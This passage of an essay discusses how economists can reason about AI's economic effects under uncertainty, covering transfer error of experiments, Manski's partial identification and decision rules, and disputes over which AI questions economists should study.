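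Development economists have compared these errors using real data. Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, asked whether a policymaker should trust an experiment from another place or a cruder, possibly biased comparison from the right place. Across studies of microcredit, migration and education, the cruder local comparisons had a lower average squared error. Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, made the same comparison for the gap in learning between private and public schools. Relying only on rigorous studies from elsewhere produced errors typically three times as large as those from a simple regression in each country, although this result depends on assumptions about how biased the regressions are.

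Even similar programmes can have very different effects. Pritchett (2023) cites work by Noam Angrist and Rachael Meager showing that the estimated effects of matching lessons to what pupils already know differed about tenfold between studies. The World Bank economist Berk Özler agreed with Pritchett and Sandefur's warning about external validity but found little else of interest in an earlier version of their paper.

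These results don't apply directly to AI. Pritchett compared foreign experiments with flawed local data, but there is no local data on an economy run by machines. The alternative is a model, and the size of its error is also unknown. The 10 and the 8 in the example are invented, and economists have no real figures to replace them.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) show in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* how to estimate the range of a model's likely error in a new setting. Using data from many groups of people who had put a cash value on simple gambles, they fitted a model to some of the groups, checked its predictions on others, and repeated this for different splits. The spread of errors gives a reliable range for the error in a new group, provided that the new group and the old ones are like random draws from the same population. An economist would need data from many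 automated economies to do this for transformative AI.

Their results give theory modest support. Flexible machine-learning methods predicted slightly better within most groups, but standard economic models were more reliable in new ones. Near the bad end of the range, a leading economic model's error was 2.6 times a benchmark for the lowest achievable error, compared with 6.4 times for one of the machine-learning methods. The difference seemed to arise when the new group faced different gambles, and it almost disappeared when every group faced the same ones. Theory may therefore be most useful when conditions change, although choosing between gambles is very different from automating an economy.

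Economists can at least measure how well results transfer from one generation of AI to the next. In METR's first trial, programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, with a sampling error of about 9 points. When ten of them took part again with newer tools, they took 18 percent less time. A prediction based on the first result would have been wrong by 37 points. Chance could explain part of that, and METR considers the second estimate unreliable. Still, the transfer error was probably larger than the sampling error, even though the two trials shared some participants, and a fully automated economy would differ from the first trial much more than the second trial did.

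### Reporting a range

The econometrician Charles Manski thinks economists are too eager to give a single number. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. He recommends partial identification, which means starting with the weakest assumptions, reporting the range of answers they allow, and then showing how each further assumption narrows that range.

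Suppose that researchers have studied tasks making up 20 percent of all labour costs, and that AI saves 27 percent on them on average. They know nothing about the other 80 percent of tasks, where AI might save anything from 0 to 100 percent. If $u$ is the unknown average saving on those tasks, then

$$\text{overall saving}=0.2\times 27\%+0.8\times u$$

This is 5.4 percent if $u$ is 0 and 85.4 percent if $u$ is 100. The range is 80 points wide because researchers haven't studied 80 percent of the tasks. Repeating the old trials with a million more workers wouldn't narrow it, but studying another 20 percent of tasks would cut it to 60 points. The lower limit of zero for $u$ is an assumption, since METR's first trial found that AI slowed people down. It seems safe in the long run, because firms can stop using a tool that wastes their time.

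Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges:

| Assumption about the unstudied tasks | Overall saving |
|---|---|
| AI saves anything from 0 to 100 percent | 5–85% |
| AI saves at least as much as on the studied tasks | 27–85% |
| AI saves no more than on the studied tasks | 5–27% |
| AI saves no more than on the studied tasks, and nothing on half of the unstudied ones | 5–16% |
| AI saves the same on average as on the studied tasks | 27% |

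Acemoglu's argument that experimenters tend to pick easy tasks supports the third row. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly might prefer the second row. The last row gives a single number by treating the studied tasks as a random sample of all tasks, even though researchers chose them for convenience. A reader who rejects any of these assumptions can see how much of the precision depended on it.

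Combining ranges from different sources can also give a narrower range. In one of Manski's examples, three doctors' records put the survival rate with a treatment at 40 to 70 percent, 20 to 60 percent, and 50 to 100 percent, respectively. If the doctors' patients would respond equally well, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 percent. Comparing ranges can also reveal mistakes, because if they do not overlap, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

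Manski criticises both sides of the methodological dispute. He says that economists who insist on clean designs often switch to a question they can answer precisely and so "sacrifice relevance for certitude". In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, he also faults economists who build full models for making assumptions they cannot defend and then calculating the best policy as if those assumptions were true. The published growth forecasts fit a pattern he calls "dueling certitudes", in which each side makes exact predictions from different assumptions.

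An obvious objection to honest ranges is that they are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but later decided that its numbers were too large to be useful. Growth theory has the same problem, since weak assumptions about AI allow anything from ordinary to explosive growth. A range this wide is little help in predicting what will happen, but it may still be enough for choosing a policy.

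### Choosing a policy without choosing a theory

In this hypothetical example, a government is deciding whether to build a system for paying people who lose their jobs to AI. The table gives the total loss in billions of dollars, including the cost of the system and any harm it fails to prevent. The figures are made up.

| | Few people lose their jobs | Many people lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
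| Wait | 0 | 200 |
| Run a pilot | 10 | 100 |
| Build the full system | 60 | 80 |

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is the full system, which never loses more than 80. Under minimax regret, a decision-maker compares each option with the one that would have been best, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here that is the pilot, which is never more than 20 worse than the best choice. Waiting could turn out 120 worse than the full system, and the full system could turn out 60 worse than waiting.

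A government willing to use probabilities could minimise the average loss instead. The pilot is then best if the chance of mass job losses is between about 9 and 71 percent. Two economists who put the chance at 15 and 65 percent disagree widely but should give the same advice. Better evidence would matter only if it could push the estimate out of that range. If one adviser said 2.5 percent and another 25 percent, the government would have much more reason to find out who was right, because only the second estimate supports the pilot.

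The rules that avoid probabilities are very sensitive to which possibilities are listed. If someone adds a catastrophe that only an enormously expensive programme can prevent, both maximin and minimax regret may favour the programme, however far-fetched the catastrophe is. Manski says that the list should contain only credible possibilities. But economists disagree about which theories of AI are credible, so they would still have part of the original dispute when deciding what to list. The method also cannot handle possibilities that nobody has thought of.

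A government can also divide people between policies. Suppose it wants to retrain office workers. Training for care work would raise their pay by $4,000 to $6,000 a year, and training to supervise AI systems would raise it by $1,000 to $13,000. Under maximin, the government would send everyone to the care course. Under minimax regret, it would send 64 percent to the AI course and the rest to the care course, which limits the average loss relative to the best choice to about $3,200 per worker a year. The loss could reach $9,000 if everyone took the care course and $5,000 if everyone took the AI course. If the government assigns places by lottery, it also gets an experiment, and can change the split as the results come in.

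Averaging the rival models is simpler, but it can make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose one model predicts growth of 3 percent, another predicts 20 percent, and one of them is right. The average forecast of 11.5 percent has a squared error of about 72, while the two models' squared errors average about 145. The average forecast's smaller error follows from algebra, whether or not either model contains any insight. And a budget designed for 11.5 percent growth might suit neither 3 percent nor 20 percent. Climate scientists face the same problem, with several dozen modelling groups and no agreed best model. Manski and two co-authors argue that policymakers should keep the credible models separate and choose a policy that would do tolerably well whichever of them is true.

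### What should economists study?

Individual economists also have to decide which questions to work on. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, Akerlof (2020) argues that the profession rewards "hard" (precise) work and neglects important problems that economists can only approach in a "soft" way. He wants journals and promotion committees to tolerate a much wider range of methods. The error comparison supports him up to a point, since a profession that counts sampling error but ignores transfer error will overrate well-identified answers to nearby questions.

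Joel Becker, writing as joelbkr, goes further and says economists should leave ordinary studies of "yesterday's AI" to work on three questions: how soon AI will sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow, and what governments should do about it. He compares the situation to early 2020, when few people around him took COVID seriously. He thinks economists should speak up even if colleagues consider them cranks, because others may privately agree.

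Becker thinks questions about jobs and the spread of AI matter mainly if they affect how much AI companies could soon produce. Moll and Imas would presumably disagree, because they think slow adoption is a main reason not to expect explosive growth. Which research is most important therefore depends partly on who is right about growth, which the research is supposed to find out. Economists therefore have a good reason not to all move to the same questions.

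Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to how the profession uses its best people. The development economist Esther Duflo had popularised the idea of the economist as a plumber who carefully fixes small problems. Bryan wrote that this was a fine job for World Bank staff but "a crazy use of the intelligence of our otherwise leading scholars". He made a milder version of the argument in VoxEU's *What randomisation can and cannot do*, written after Duflo, Abhijit Banerjee and Michael Kremer won the 2019 Nobel Prize. He gives the example of using any experiment on temporary teachers in rural Zambia in 2019 to predict whether such teachers will be worth hiring in the Indian state of Bihar in 2039. He suggests that any link between the two will be mostly theoretical, for example that temporary teachers are better value where they are cheap for their level of skill.

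Bryan is just as dismissive of many AI experiments. On Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, Justified Posteriors, he described a typical experiment as measuring how much 2025 AI helps with ten minutes of work, and asked "Who cares?" He would rather know how much AI speeds up particular kinds of science and robotics, and what holds each of them back.

But Bryan also said that ambitious field experiments inside companies are now a good choice for young economists. He expects people whose main skill is solving models to struggle to find jobs because AI has become so good at it, while running an experiment in a company still takes people. When Fradkin pointed out that Bryan had just argued against this kind of work, Bryan replied that the relative costs had changed. He still thinks it's a bad idea to run experiments without theory or history, and he wants economists to keep writing models, even if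 AI does the algebra.

Fradkin defended the plumbers on different grounds. He argued that economists have no agreed standard for what is worth studying, so many avoid a method until someone prominent uses it. When leading scholars ran experiments and surveys, they made such work acceptable for others who were better suited to it. Bryan agreed. The same reasoning helps to justify the NBER conference, because young economists can more safely write about an automated economy after well-known ones have done so.

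### The case for staying strict

Defenders of strict standards can point to development economics before it had them. Bryan's VoxEU article, despite its criticisms, says that before the experiments, policy in the field followed the impressions of donors and managers. The World Bank recommended a long list of projects with little evidence that they worked. One report on computer kiosks in rural India said that few had proved commercially viable, yet referred to "the success of the initiative" when proposing more. Banerjee concluded that the most useful thing an economist could do was "stand up for hard evidence".

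Small loans to poor women are a larger example. The idea won a Nobel Peace Prize and attracted enormous sums before anyone had tested it rigorously. Many intelligent people funded the loans because the stories about them were plausible, but the loans did much less than these funders expected. When Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues studied a random rollout in Hyderabad, they found no long-run effect on education, health or business profits.

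Confident claims about AI could do similar damage. Bryan expects some AI companies' bad predictions about jobs to provoke harmful laws, such as bans on data centres. In an award speech, Manski (2026) pointed out that false certainty also hides the value of research and of strategies for coping with uncertainty. A government that thinks it knows the answer won't fund research or prepare to be wrong. Becker himself concedes that some of the hurried economics papers on COVID "weren't great".

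This is a strong argument against asserting things without evidence, but a weaker one against studying them. The kiosk report did harm by claiming a success that its own facts contradicted. If it had said that kiosks might help under certain conditions, and that nobody yet knew whether those conditions held, it would have been a reason to run a trial. Relaxing the standard seems right when a decision can't wait, the available clean estimates are of something clearly different, and economists report the full range their assumptions allow. It seems wrong when the decision can wait a year and someone could run the relevant experiment in that time.

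### Compromises in practice

Economists can publish scenarios along with the events that would indicate which one is happening. Bryan came close to this. He had asked senior people at AI companies when AI would make a discovery as important as the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding about how to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. Their answers ranged from 2027 to 2029. Bryan said a proof resolving something like the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, would count if AI produced it autonomously.

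People could still argue about whether AI had worked autonomously, and Bryan also said that such results don't by themselves imply a sudden takeoff in growth. A trigger is useful only if its author defines it precisely and says what should change when it happens. For instance, a government could commit to expanding its pilot nationwide if employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 5 percent in a year.

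Sensitivity analysis, in which a modeller reruns a model with many different inputs, is easier and already common. Tadepalli's estimate of a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion came from this method. It shows which inputs matter most, but it covers only the uncertainty inside one set of equations. If a model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, varying its inputs won't show how much that computing power matters. Readers should therefore treat the range from a single model as too narrow.

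Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to explain away mistakes. Bryan, who has worked on surveys of economists and AI researchers, says that some of the surveys are now old enough to check, and that everyone's forecasts for a difficult mathematics test were too low, even those that had seemed crazy. Fradkin doubts that economists are good at forecasting or that such surveys are worth much. Bryan replies that spending $10 million to decide where to put $10 billion is easily worth it. The spending is worth it if the forecasts improve the decision, but the record so far covers AI's abilities better than its effects on growth.

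The most promising compromise may be to use theory to design the experiment. Kremer and Edward Miguel suspected that treating children for worms would also protect their neighbours, so they randomised whole schools, and found that attendance rose even in villages up to 4 kilometres away. A trial that randomised individual children would have understated the benefit, because untreated classmates would have gained too. Pritchett gives the older example of the negative income tax experiments, American trials of payments to people with low incomes. Economists designed them to measure how people's working hours respond to income and wages, so that they could use the results to assess many policies, including untried ones.

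Cunningham and colleagues followed the same principle when they suggested that AI companies give randomly chosen research teams different amounts of staff and computing power. This experiment would estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which growth models could apply to any number of AI researchers. The elasticity might change as AI improves, so companies would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If the estimate stayed near 0.5 through four generations, using it for the fifth would be reasonable. If it moved from 0.3 to 1.5, economists would at least have measured how badly such results transfer.
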